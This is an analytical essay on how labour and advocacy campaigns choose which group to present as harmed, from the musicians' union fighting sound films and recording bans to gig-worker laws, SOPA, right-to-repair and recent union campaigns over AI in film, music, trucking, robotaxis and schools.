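Cinemas hired musicians to accompany silent films, and the grander ones in cities had full orchestras. Films with recorded sound arrived in 1927 and had almost replaced silent films by 1930. Exhibitors Herald-World (1929), a cinema trade paper, reported that 5,000 musicians had already lost their jobs. Time's *Weber v. Robots* gave an estimate of 10,000 from Joseph Weber, president of the American Federation of Musicians, the union to which most professional musicians belonged. *A New Sound of Music*, H-Soz-Kult's review of the historian James Kraft's book on the period, quotes his view that for working musicians as a group "the impact of technological change was devastating".

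The union responded with advertisements that presented the audience as the harmed group. According to *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953), the union avoided any suggestion of workers fighting machines and argued that mechanical music debased the art. The first advertisement, in October 1929, showed a robot plucking a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. Later ones showed the robot robbing people of live performances. Exhibitors Herald-World reported that the money came from a fund to which the 30,000 members in theatre orchestras had contributed for 18 months. This is consistent with Olson's account of collective action, since a fairly small group with a great deal to lose paid to tell a much larger group that it was also being harmed.

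In 1930 the union invited the public to join a Music Defense League by posting a signed newspaper coupon. Members declared their opposition to the removal of live music from theatres but did not promise to avoid sound films. More than three million coupons came back. The campaign cost nearly a million dollars over two years, or about 33 cents per coupon. Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018), a popular history of the advertisements, quotes a Montana newspaper's prediction that people would go on preferring mechanical music because it was cheaper and reached isolated communities. The number of picture houses employing musicians fell from 4,000 to 458 by 1950. Leiter credits the League with slowing the loss of jobs a little. His evidence that it kept up interest in live music includes a newspaper's interviews with six people.

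The musicians' union named a very broad group as harmed, but hardly any organisations joined its campaign. Newspapers printed friendly editorials, which Leiter attributes partly to the union's spending on advertising space. Local merchants in more than 120 cities sponsored concerts for a "Living Music Day", and the union supplied the bands for free, but very few branches repeated the event. Harvard Business Reports (1930) noted that other theatre trades had gone on strike in sympathy with musicians in a few places, while the national union stayed neutral. Communists in some of the larger branches wanted a merger with the other entertainment unions, but Weber opposed them.

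### The recording ban and the children's orchestra

James Petrillo, who ran the Chicago branch and became national president in 1940, had never cared much for the argument about art. He said that musicians differed from other displaced workers because they made the recordings that replaced them. In this version, only musicians were harmed, and they could act without anyone's help by refusing to record. The union's members stopped making records from 1 August 1942. 99% Invisible's *One Year* describes Judy Garland, Count Basie and Bing Crosby all recording in the last week of July.

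Leiter reports a Gallup poll at the end of that summer in which 73 per cent wanted the government to take legal action to stop Petrillo and 12 per cent did not. The broadcasters' trade association portrayed him as a villain and made use of his middle name, Caesar. Petrillo complained that it had spent a million and a half dollars publicising the name.

Petrillo won anyway, because the record companies split before the union did. In February 1943 the union proposed that companies pay a fee on each record into a fund for unemployed musicians. The companies refused to support people they had never employed. But Decca signed in September, and most of the others followed. Columbia and RCA Victor held out for another year, and in that time Petrillo turned down President Roosevelt's request to end the ban. They gave in after the violinist Jascha Heifetz ended his exclusive contract with RCA Victor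 and signed with Decca, since other stars seemed likely to do the same. The ban had lasted more than 27 months. Eventually about 600 companies paid between a quarter of a cent and five cents on most records. Between 1947 and 1950 the money paid for nearly 19,000 free performances in schools, veterans' hospitals and other places.

Petrillo's opponents then found more sympathetic victims than record companies. In July 1942 Petrillo had made NBC cancel its concerts by the orchestra of a summer music camp at Interlochen, Michigan, because the 160 boys and girls who played in it were not union members. Leiter thinks the ban on school orchestras brought professional musicians almost no extra work. A House committee report, reprinted in the broadcasters' journal NAB Reports (1946), named the incident as one that helped prompt what became the Lea Act. The act made it a crime to force broadcasters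 to hire more people than they needed or to keep educational programmes off the air. The House approved the final version by 186 votes to 16, as Variety (1946) reported, and the Senate by 47 to 3, according to Voteview's *79th Congress > Senate > Vote 127*.

Those votes fit the pattern in recent chatbot laws, where children attract support that adult workers don't. The act also grew out of anger in Congress over "standby" fees, which broadcasters paid for union musicians who did not play, and a wider campaign against trade unions at the time.

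The musicians finally gained allies. The American Federation of Labor, to which their union belonged, voted to fight the act, and civil liberties lawyers tried to support Petrillo in court. Other unions had felt little need to defend a fee on records, but they cared about a law that might limit strikes. The Supreme Court upheld the act five to three in 1947. That year the Taft-Hartley Act also barred employers from paying into funds that a union alone controlled. After a second recording ban, which lasted most of 1948, the companies agreed to pay into a new fund under an independent trustee.

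### How the fund divided the union

The fund for displaced workers set the musicians who earned the money against those who received it, although such a fund looks like a good way to hold an alliance together. Most recording took place in the big cities, but the first distribution favored smaller branches. It gave each branch $10.43 per member, except that the three largest received only $2 for each member after the first 5,000. A branch of 15,000 would therefore have received $72,150, or about $4.80 a member, less than half the rate in a small town.

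*For the Record* (Burlingame, 1997) was published by the Recording Musicians Association, so it gives one side's account, but the main events are well documented. In 1954 recording musicians won a 10 per cent pay rise, and the union diverted all of it into the fund. In 1955 it did the same with the $25 that film musicians received whenever a studio sold one of their films to television. By one estimate, musicians in Los Angeles lost $2.5 million in nine months. They could not outvote the small branches, many of whose members were dentists, shopkeepers or machinists who played only occasionally.

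Cecil Read, a trumpeter, led the rebels. The union expelled him and a dozen supporters in 1956, and two years later they founded a rival, the Musicians Guild of America. The Guild won the right to bargain with the major film studios by 580 votes to 484. The old union regained that right in 1960, by 473 to 408, after adopting several of the Guild's policies. In 1961 the old union promised to seek a change that would give half of the record money to the musicians who had made the records, and the Guild agreed to dissolve.

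The musicians' alliance split and later reunited because the people with the largest stakes got a share of the fund and the right to vote on their own contracts. Levi and Murphy say an enduring coalition needs agreed procedures of this sort. But this was a dispute within one union, whose members have more reason to reunite than separate organisations would.

### Workers in general, then drivers

California's AB 5, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2019, was initially framed as a remedy for harm to all workers whom companies wrongly treated as freelancers, and who therefore went without sick leave or unemployment insurance. The law required a company to treat a worker as an employee unless it could show that the worker was free of its control, did work outside its usual business, and had an independent trade.

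But AB 5 exempted some occupations from the start, including doctors, lawyers, insurance agents and hairstylists. Lobbying in the final hours helped decide which ones, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California Adds More Exemptions to Controversial Independent Contractor Statute* (2020). Hinshaw, another law firm, reports that the bill's author came to accept that AB 5 had hurt freelance writers, photographers and musicians, along with "unions representing musicians and artists". In September 2020 Newsom signed AB 2257, which exempted these freelancers, as well as translators, cartographers and others. Troutman Pepper (2020) counted 15 newly eligible industries, which had lobbied hard for the change.

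Each carve-out removed a group that had a grievance against the law but might also have defended it, two months before voters decided on a much larger exception. For *Prop. 22*, ABC7 interviewed two hairdressers, whose trade was already exempt. One saw "definite perks" in being an employee but disliked the loss of flexibility, and the other said she liked her work as it was. Two interviews are weak evidence of the wider mood, and it is unclear how many of the exempted trades' associations took a side in the vote.

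Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies paid for Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that classified their drivers as independent contractors. Both sides named drivers as the harmed group. In the official voter guide, supporters said the measure protected drivers' choice to be independent and saved hundreds of thousands of jobs. Opponents said it denied drivers sick leave, healthcare and unemployment benefits so that billion-dollar companies could profit. The companies then added a much larger harmed group, their customers. Bloomberg Government's *Stoking of Pre-Uber 'Dark Ages' Drives California Ballot Message* describes an appeal to riders' memories of life before the apps.

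The companies sent customers messages through their apps, whereas the musicians had needed to buy newspaper space. Some of the messages suggested that drivers wanted to remain contractors, according to the Los Angeles Times (2020). In an earlier Los Angeles Times report (2020), the political scientist David McCuan called this use of the apps the "ultimate direct marketing".

Neither side of the Proposition 22 campaign had an obviously broader list of allies. A small business association, a drivers' alliance and the president of a Los Angeles branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, signed the argument in favour. An Uber driver, the head of a Black women's health group and the leader of the state labour federation signed the argument against. The measure passed by 58 per cent to 42. Ballotpedia's *California voters approve Prop 22, define rideshare drivers as independent contractors*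 (2020) puts contributions at $202.9 million in favour and $19.7 million against.

Because one side had so much money, nobody can tell how much the choice of harmed group mattered. A poll five weeks before the vote had the measure ahead by 53 per cent to 27, and the pollsters thought voters' good opinion of the companies was a likely reason. Still, the campaign for the measure told a large part of the electorate that they would lose something themselves, an argument AB 5's supporters lacked.

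### The drivers' law of 2025

The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) fought Proposition 22 as far as the California Supreme Court, which upheld it in 2024. The union then sponsored AB 1340, which would let ride-hailing drivers choose a union and bargain while remaining contractors. The bill excluded delivery workers, whom Proposition 22 also covered. The group that labour presented as harmed had shrunk from all misclassified workers to the drivers of two main companies.

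Uber and Lyft at first opposed the bill. They changed position in August 2025 in return for a second bill, SB 371, which reduced the insurance they must carry against accidents with uninsured motorists, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Lyft Drop Opposition to California Driver Union Bill* (2025). In statements published by the Office of Speaker Robert Rivas (2025), the union's state director called the bill a historic victory for about 800,000 drivers, while Uber's head of public policy praised a compromise that would lower costs for riders. Uber had kept the part of its 2020 message that was about customers. Newsom signed the drivers' bill on 3 October, according to *Over 800,000 gig rideshare drivers win right to form a union*, an article from SEIU 1021, one of the union's local branches.

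The deal that brought in the companies upset some drivers. Rideshare Drivers United, a Los Angeles group that had organised drivers for years, supported the bill at first. CalMatters' *Allow Uber and Lyft drivers to unionize* reports that at least one drivers' group and some labour experts objected to late amendments, which they said would make it hard for any union except the SEIU to win. By August 2026 the state labour board had found that a group linked to the SEIU had the support of at least 30 per cent of active drivers. In response, Rideshare Drivers United's *Recognition Under AB 1340 Is One Step* (2026) said drivers would need much more than bargaining. SEIU 1021 has since announced that the union won the right to represent all of the state's Uber and Lyft drivers.

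The harmed group here was very narrow, but the two organisations that spoke for these drivers disagreed about who should represent them. AB 1340 offered something only one of them could have, so their situation resembled Olson's fixed market more than his lobbying group.

### Every internet user

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate would have given prosecutors and copyright owners new ways to act against websites suspected of piracy. Film studios and record companies presented themselves and their employees as the victims. Opponents answered that all internet users would suffer, because a site might disappear over something a user had posted.

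In *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*, Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013) traced the online debate over the SOPA and PIPA bills from September 2010 to January 2012. They found that small technology news sites, established campaign groups and individuals did the investigation and criticism people expect of the press, and that traditional media then passed the results on to a wider audience. On 18 January 2012 the English-language Wikipedia closed for a day in protest, and many other sites joined in. Two days later the leaders of both chambers postponed the bills, which Congress never revived.

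The closure made a general danger personal, because people who had never heard of either bill tried to look up a fact that day and could not. The musicians' union had also told the public what it would lose, but only after the orchestras had gone and audiences had found that they liked sound films. The internet campaign had another advantage, which was that it only needed to stop the bills. Its supporters did not have to agree on a replacement law, and they could win with one week of strong public pressure.

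Benkler and colleagues drew their evidence from what people published. In the journal version of the study, they acknowledge that it omits the planning and coalition building that took place in meetings, phone calls and emails. A map of links between websites can therefore make an alliance look more spontaneous than it was. It can't show what the companies and campaign groups promised one another, or whether anyone expected to work together again.

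The study also ends in the month of victory, so it doesn't cover what happened afterwards, which was mixed. Facebook had signed an advertisement against SOPA in November 2011, alongside Google and Mozilla. Within months it supported a bill on sharing information about cyber threats, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), another leading opponent of SOPA, fought on privacy grounds. Facebook presumably expected the new bill to protect it from lawsuits, whereas SOPA would have exposed it to them.

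Part of the alliance came together again on copyright, however. EFF, Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, all of which had opposed SOPA, also opposed AB 412, as did the technology industry's lobbyists, though for different reasons. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's theory would explain both outcomes if the members share a view of copyright and very little else. On that reading, campaigners who said SOPA would harm every internet user recruited a great many people for one fight, but the organisations involved kept their old interests and did not form a broader alliance.

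### From cars to every device

Right-to-repair laws require manufacturers to supply owners and independent workshops with parts, tools and instructions. The campaign broadened its framing in stages. According to Statista, Massachusetts passed the first such law for cars in 2012. Colorado then passed laws covering wheelchairs in 2022 and farm machinery in 2023, and New York passed the first comprehensive law on consumer electronics. Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026) reports that 13 states had some kind of repair law by July 2026.

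Campaigners kept appealing to narrow groups after they had found a broad one. In 2025 the governor of Washington State signed two repair bills with the same sponsor on the same day. In comments published by Washington House Democrats, the sponsor said the electronics bill was for "everyday Washingtonians and small businesses", who deserve to fix their own devices. The other was for people with disabilities, whose families had waited weeks or months for wheelchair repairs. Because the bills were separate, the sponsor could use both frames, and a member who cared about only one of the groups could vote for that bill alone.

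Texas became the first Republican-led state with an electronics repair law that same year, according to iFixit's *Texas Is Fixin’ to Fix Repair*. iFixit sells repair parts and tools, so it has a commercial interest in these laws. PC Gamer's *Right to repair bill in Texas has been signed into law* reports that nobody voted against the bill. It covers devices worth more than $50 but excludes medical products, motor vehicles and game consoles.

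Carve-outs had a different effect here than they had on AB 5. A trade exempted from AB 5 knew it had won something and could stop campaigning. The Texas exceptions took a benefit away from console owners, who probably didn't notice. Consumer Reports' *Do You Have the Right to Repair?* found that 76 per cent of Americans were unsure whether they had such a right, as were 71 per cent even in the five states that then had digital repair laws. Device owners are a diffuse interest in Olson's sense. They approve of these laws when legislators ask, but people in the repair business do the steady campaigning.

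The right-to-repair campaign has a permanent organisation, the Repair Association, which publishes a model bill for the states and revised it for 2026. Its *Right to Repair Legislation* says that the new version recommends excluding only motor vehicles and lets each state consider other exclusions. The general bill therefore leaves out car owners, the group with which the campaign began. They may not need it where they have their own law, and carmakers have less reason to fight a bill that doesn't cover them.

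A right-to-repair win for one group has not always led to a win for the next. Massachusetts, which started with cars, has had electronics bills before its legislature since at least 2017, and Waste Dive describes the latest as similar to the earlier ones. The laws also differ in strength. Colorado and Oregon prohibit "parts pairing", in which software rejects a replacement part that the manufacturer hasn't approved, according to Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Right to Repair Landscape in 2026* (2026). A count of 13 states gives equal weight to a law on wheelchairs and a law on nearly every electronic device.

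### The alliances before and after

| Campaign | People named as harmed | Allies at the time | At the next contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musicians, 1929–31 | Audiences | Some newspapers and shopkeepers, three million coupon signers | The union acted almost alone in 1942 |
| Musicians, 1942–48 | Displaced musicians | Few at first, other unions after 1946 | Recording musicians left in 1958 and later returned |
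| AB 5, 2019 | All misclassified workers | Trade unions | Exempted trades had less reason to help, while the unions fought on |
| Proposition 22, 2020 | Drivers and riders | App companies, some small business and civil rights leaders | Uber and Lyft made a deal with the SEIU in 2025 |
| SOPA and PIPA, 2012 | Every internet user | Technology companies, digital rights groups, volunteers | Divided over cyber security, partly together on copyright |
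| Right to repair, 2012–26 | Owners of one product after another, then of most devices | Repair businesses, consumer and disability advocates | The same campaign continued from state to state |

Four cases can disprove a universal rule but can't show how often anything happens. People remember these campaigns because they had dramatic results, and a coalition that fell apart in its first month would have left a thinner record. The campaigns also differed in nearly everything besides their frames. One had a strike, one had $200 million, one could take an encyclopaedia offline, and one could try again in another state whenever it lost. Choosing which contest counts as "the next contest" is also a matter of judgement, because the SOPA alliance looks broken if it is the cyber security bill and fairly sound if it is AB 412.

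Within those limits, the cases show that a campaign that names a broad group as harmed can either fail or succeed. The Music Defense League had millions of members and changed almost nothing, while a campaign to defend every internet user won within months. The difference was whether supporters could do anything that hurt the other side. Naming a narrow group was no safer, as the quarrels among musicians and among drivers show.

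The prediction that concessions break up alliances based on interests holds up reasonably well. The fund split the musicians, and the bargain over AB 1340 divided the drivers. But the Guild's members went back, and the SEIU was still campaigning for drivers five years after it lost to the app companies at the ballot box, despite a court defeat and little prospect of quick success. Exceptions in repair laws have not caused a comparable split.

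Schattschneider's idea that losers widen a conflict fits these campaigns less well. It fits the musicians in 1929 and the app companies, which lost in the legislature in 2019 and appealed to the whole electorate. But after their own defeats, the musicians and the drivers' union asked for less on behalf of fewer people, and both then won. By that time each had something to trade. Petrillo could keep the best-known players in the country out of the studios, and the SEIU's allies in Sacramento could offer Uber and Lyft cheaper insurance.

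## Artists, drivers and teachers

Screenwriters and actors were among the first workers to win limits on AI, and they did it by striking. Truck drivers turned to legislators and then to the courts, while a teachers' union signed a contract with one of the companies it wanted governments to regulate. Each group has had to decide whether to present AI as a threat to its own members or to the wider public.

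### Screenwriters and actors on strike

The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, went on strike against the Hollywood studios on 2 May 2023, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, followed in July. Pay was the main issue, but both unions also wanted limits on AI. Screenwriters worried that studios would get first drafts from software and pay people less to fix them. Actors worried that a studio could scan a performer once and use the copy for years. Each union could name the victims and the companies responsible, and was already negotiating with those companies.

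The screenwriters settled in September after 148 days. Under their contract, studios can't treat AI as an author or make writers use it, and must disclose when material they give writers came from AI. The actors settled in November. Their contract requires a performer's consent before a studio makes a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of the performer's voice or body. Both contracts still allow studios to use AI. The screenwriters and studios did not settle whether studios may train models on old scripts, and the screenwriters reserved the right to argue about it later.

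Most of the help came from people who worked on the same productions. For example, many of the Teamsters who drive for film crews refused to cross picket lines. They had a clear reason, since they would want the same support in their next dispute.

SAG-AFTRA kept campaigning with others after it had its contract. In September 2024 Governor Newsom signed two California laws on digital replicas that the union had supported. That month the union also asked him to sign SB 1047. The bill addressed catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models, which has little to do with acting, and Newsom vetoed it. The union also supported AB 2013 and AB 412, the two bills on training data.

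This is evidence against the prediction that concessions break up alliances based on interests. The evidence is mild because a union gives up very little by writing a letter of support, and because the concession came in a three-year contract that bound only the companies that had signed it. Video game companies had a separate contract, and performers struck against them for almost eleven months, until June 2025, to get similar protection.

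### A right for singers, then for everyone

Tennessee, the home of the country music business, passed the ELVIS Act, which its supporters called the first law against AI copies of a person's voice. No legislator voted against it, and Governor Bill Lee signed it in a Nashville music bar in March 2024 with country singers beside him. The state already protected people's names and likenesses. The act added their voices, and allows lawsuits against anyone who distributes a tool made mainly for unauthorised copying. It covers every individual, although the publicity focused on singers.

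The federal NO FAKES bill has broadened in the same way. It would create an intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026) and require online platforms to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). When the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in June 2026, its sponsor Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, spoke of protecting people "from artists and songwriters to students and everyday Americans" (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

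The alliance behind the bill is unusually varied. Fuster (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*, reports on an open letter from the actors' union endorsing the bill. Siler (2026), in *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*, names the Recording Academy, the musicians' organisation that awards the Grammys, as another supporter. Record companies, film studios, OpenAI and IBM backed earlier versions. AI developers could support the bill because it restricts copies of particular people but not the use of training data.

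The wider frame brought in at least one ally from outside entertainment, the American Medical Association. Doctors would have had little reason to join a campaign for singers, but in *Senate panel passes NO FAKES Act; AMA urges Congressional approval*, the association's chief executive complained that people were using AI to impersonate trusted voices and promote unproven treatments.

It also brought in opponents, because if everyone has a right over their own likeness, anyone who depicts another person may face a claim. The Electronic Frontier Foundation signed a letter against the bill, and Mullin (2026) argued in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress.

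The committee approved the bill unanimously. On 30 September 2026, Blackburn tried to pass it by a procedure that any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Republican who had voted for it in committee, objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) says that he was concerned about satire, such as The Onion's, and AI images like those President Trump shares.

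Cruz pointed out that his law against publishing sexually explicit images without consent was the only major AI-related bill this Congress had passed. That law addresses a narrower harm than NO FAKES does, and hardly anyone defends the people who cause it. But Raw Story also reports a long quarrel between the two senators and a failed attempt to combine NO FAKES with preemption and children's online safety, so bargaining may have delayed NO FAKES more than the breadth of the right it would create.

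### Creators and the companies that own their work

Many artists don't own the rights to their work, so "artists" and "all rights holders" are different groups. Record companies often own singers' recordings, and the ELVIS Act lets a company sue over unauthorised copies of the voice of a singer it has under exclusive contract. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor who studies likeness rights, has warned that a right to license their own likeness could leave performers with less control over it, since companies can ask them to sign that right away. Earlier versions of NO FAKES limited licences for living adults to ten years, which is still a large part of most singers' careers.

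In Britain, creators and rights-holding companies have campaigned together. In December 2024 the government proposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) reports that more than 40 organisations joined the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, which started that month. They included creators' groups, such as the Association of Illustrators and the Society of Authors, and the Publishers Association, which represents publishing companies.

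Their allies in the House of Lords tried to use the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about other subjects, to make developers disclose the copyrighted works they used. Baroness Kidron, a film director, proposed amendments to do this. The Lords voted for versions of them several times in 2025, with public support from musicians such as Elton John and Paul McCartney, but the government's majority in the Commons removed them each time. When the bill became law in June 2025, the coalition had won only a promise of an economic assessment and a report within nine months.

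The coalition gained more from what followed. The government had consulted the public on its opt-out plan. Of those who answered the online questionnaire, 88 per cent wanted developers to obtain licences in every case, and 3 per cent supported the plan. Most respondents had a stake in the outcome, so these figures are weak evidence of British public opinion. In its March 2026 report, the government said it no longer had a preferred option. The campaigners had stopped a change in the law, which they could do without agreeing on how to share any money.

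Sharing the money from AI licensing divides authors and publishers. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors a deal in which a technology company would pay $5,000 to train on a book for three years, split equally between author and publisher. The author would receive about $830 a year, while a publisher with 1,000 such books would receive $2.5 million in total. Those authors could refuse, but some academics published by Taylor & Francis complained that nobody had asked them before its parent company, Informa, sold Microsoft access to its catalogue for an initial $10 million.

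Universal and Warner, two of the three biggest record companies, sued the AI song generators Suno and Udio in 2024. By the end of 2025 Universal had settled with Udio and Warner had settled with both, and they planned licensed services together. The companies said artists could choose whether to take part, but did not publish how they would divide the income. Irving Azoff, who founded the Music Artists Coalition, predicted artists would end up with scraps.

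A catalogue owner can therefore sue, settle for most of what it wanted, and leave an alliance over training data. Its departure may also weaken the creators' case. AB 412 exempted licensed material, so a developer that licensed enough catalogues could have avoided answering individual illustrators. The record companies still support NO FAKES, where they and the singers both want to stop imitations.

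Creators also disagree among themselves. In a July 2026 revision of their study, Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein compared public debate with an earlier survey of 252 practising American artists. Sixty per cent of the artists thought AI art models threatened art workers, and 46 per cent thought AI was a positive development for art. Fifty-five held both views. Only 18 artists shared the most common full set of answers. They saw AI as both a threat and a benefit, wanted developers to disclose what they train on, claimed ownership of the results, and were willing to donate work for training without payment.

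However, 81 per cent of respondents agreed that disclosure should be mandatory. An alliance of artists is therefore likely to be more united behind a right to know, which both AB 412 and Kidron's amendments contained, than behind a payment scheme. This evidence is limited because the sample included 108 painters but only six illustrators.

Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein argue mainly that public debate leaves out what artists think. They took 125 documents from the first page of Google results, divided them into 1,736 passages, and used software to sort these into 20 topics. They then rewrote the artists' answers as short sentences and sorted them into the same topics. About 95 per cent of the sentences fell into two topics, one about whether AI art is authentic and one about AI as a creative partner. None fell into the three topics about copyright and legal defences.

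The map may overstate the gap. The software placed opposite answers about AI's usefulness together, apparently because they were all first-person statements about art. To check for this, the researchers compared the answers with short sentences from the public documents, and the gap remained. But those sentences came from journalists, lawyers and academics, who would sound different from artists even when they agreed with them. The survey answers are therefore better evidence than the map.

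Creators in the United States have also tried to organise separately from the companies. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and others launched the Creators Coalition on AI in December 2025. It wants consent and payment for training data, as well as job protection and safeguards against deepfakes, so a musician whose label has already signed a licence would still have reasons to join.

### Truck drivers and road safety

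The Teamsters, who represent many American truck drivers, have asked state legislators to require a person in every self-driving truck. In 2023 they won large majorities in both chambers of California's legislature for AB 316, which covered vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). The union's main reason was jobs, but it talked as much about safety, which concerns everyone who uses a motorway. Tom Lackey, a Republican co-author of the bill, was a retired highway patrol sergeant.

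The safety argument widened the support, but it also gave Newsom an answer. When he vetoed AB 316 in September 2023, he wrote that existing law already let the Department of Motor Vehicles regulate such trucks, in consultation with the highway patrol and other experts. He addressed jobs separately, asking the state's labour agency to discuss ways to soften the effect on employment. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024. A third attempt to protect truckers failed in 2025, the Mountain View Voice reported.

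In April 2026 California's DMV adopted rules for driverless trucks. California had been the only state to prohibit the trucks, partly because unions objected, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). The department's director said that the rules would support the industry while improving public safety, so he defended them with the broader of the union's own two arguments, safety.

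The Teamsters sued the DMV and other state agencies in August 2026, asking the court to block the rules on the ground that the administration had introduced them improperly. The union called the rules "an existential threat" to union jobs. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) gives the union's estimate as about 400,000 jobs. After three defeats in Sacramento, the union emphasised its own members' jobs, whereas Schattschneider would have expected it to look for a still larger group. This emphasis suits a lawsuit, because a judge considers who the rules would injure rather than how many supporters the union has.

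The case also made the union easier to criticise. In 2026 the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published an opinion article, *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it*, which praised the Teamsters for adapting to earlier technology and called their new course obstructionist.

### Robotaxis and their passengers

Disputes over driverless taxis have followed similar lines, but the industry has more evidence and more sympathetic allies. In 2025 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was preparing to enter Boston. City councillors debated requiring a human safety specialist in every self-driving vehicle, and unions including the Teamsters and organisers of app drivers formed Labor United Against Waymo. In February 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a plan to allow robotaxis outside New York City because too few legislators supported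 it.

Waymo mostly replies with crash figures. In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with the number expected from human drivers on similar roads. The robotaxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. The distance was too short to show much about deaths. American drivers kill fewer than 1.3 people per 100 million miles, so even they would be expected to cause less than one death over that distance. The figures also come from cars on city streets, so they don't show how a 36-tonne truck would do on a motorway.

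Waymo makes the same comparison when one of its cars hits someone. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The company said that the car had braked to under six miles an hour and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Such comparisons make the union's safety argument harder to use. Friis and Riley's survey suggested that objections based on performance weaken as the technology improves.

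Waymo has also found groups to speak for its passengers. It works with the National Federation of the Blind, whose members often cannot drive and sometimes meet drivers who refuse to carry guide dogs. It also works with Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which has put a well-known road safety group on the industry's side of an argument that the union began. The app companies won over riders in a similar way in their campaign for Proposition 22.

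The drivers have had little bargaining power. Film studios could not replace their actors in 2023, but a robotaxi company does not employ the drivers it displaces, so they can't harm it by striking. The drivers have kept most of their allies, largely other unions, but by the end of 2026 they had won no Californian law after three years of campaigning.

### A teachers' union and its sponsors

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), by contrast, has partnered with AI companies. In July 2025 it announced a National Academy for AI Instruction, a training centre for teachers, with its New York City branch and three of these companies. Microsoft promised $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI $10 million, and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers, so the companies' contribution comes to about $57 per teacher.

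The AFT continued to criticise the technology while taking the money. In May its president set out ten proposals for teaching in the AI era in a speech to the National Press Club, *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on* (Weingarten, 2026). The union had also left the social network X that January because of AI-generated images of child abuse, and it has signed letters in support of regulation. It rarely presents teachers as the main victims of AI and talks more often about pupils.

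On 8 September 2026 the union and Microsoft announced a National AI Safety and Privacy Standard for schools. AFT (2026) called the standard's protections for students, families and educators legally enforceable, and said the parties had negotiated for months because there were no meaningful state or federal rules. The standard is a private agreement, so it does not bind developers who have not signed it. Weingarten later said that Anthropic had also reached a binding agreement, but she did not mention OpenAI, the academy's other large sponsor.

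People on several sides objected to the AFT's agreement with Microsoft. Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI, AFT and Microsoft Reach* (2026) reports that Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, applauded the agreement but condemned Congress for leaving the job to a union, and asked whether AI products belonged in schools at all. The World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to union leaders, attacked the union in *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) for dealing with a company that funds its academy. Vice President JD Vance accused the AFT of making a deal to put AI in schools. Weingarten replied in *Response to JD Vance’s Misinformation* (2026) that the union could not make such a deal because it does not run schools, and that the agreement only covers data privacy where a district already uses AI.

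On 15 September, a week after the union reached its agreement, Weingarten spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, a gathering on AI whose other speakers included the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. The same day, as AFT (2026) announced, she asked the Treasury secretary to investigate the AI industry's debts, which she thought could threaten the pensions of the union's 1.875 million members. Those pensions are as narrow an interest as any in these disputes, but they depend on the whole economy. Then, in AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), she urged officials to make safety as important as innovation.

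The companies' money has not bought the AFT's silence, but it may have affected which demands the union makes. Fairplay can ask whether schools should use AI at all, a question that would be awkward for a union with an academy that trains teachers to use it. There is no way to tell what the AFT would have asked for without the money.

### Speaking for all workers

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, has tried to cover all these occupations. It started an AI initiative in October 2025 under the slogan "workers first". Its member unions include SAG-AFTRA and the AFT, but the Teamsters left in 2005. In December 2023 the federation agreed with Microsoft to discuss AI with workers and develop policy together, an example the AFT later followed.

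In February 2026 the federation's president, Liz Shuler, joined state labour leaders in Sacramento to pressure Newsom. The Mendocino Voice's *Union leaders have a message for Newsom* (2026) reports that they warned him he would have to address AI's effect on workers if he wanted to be president. Bloomberg Law's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026) reports that the speakers included union officials from Nevada and other states that vote early in the Democratic presidential primaries, and that they made their support in 2028 conditional on tougher rules.

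The union leaders spoke for all workers but asked for particular laws. According to San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI*, California's labour federation planned to sponsor or support two dozen bills during the year. Newsom's first response was broader than any of these bills. *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), issued by his office in May, announced an order telling state agencies to prepare workers, small businesses and communities for disruption. The order grouped union members with the small firms that opponents of regulation usually name as victims, and it called for preparation rather than limits on AI.

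The unions made progress with the separate bills. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill setting general rules for employers' use of automated systems to manage staff. CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026) reports that on the last day for signing bills in September 2026, he accepted limits on the use of AI in patient care and in dismissals. Nurses have an obvious interest in the patient care law, and so do patients, whether or not they belong to a union.

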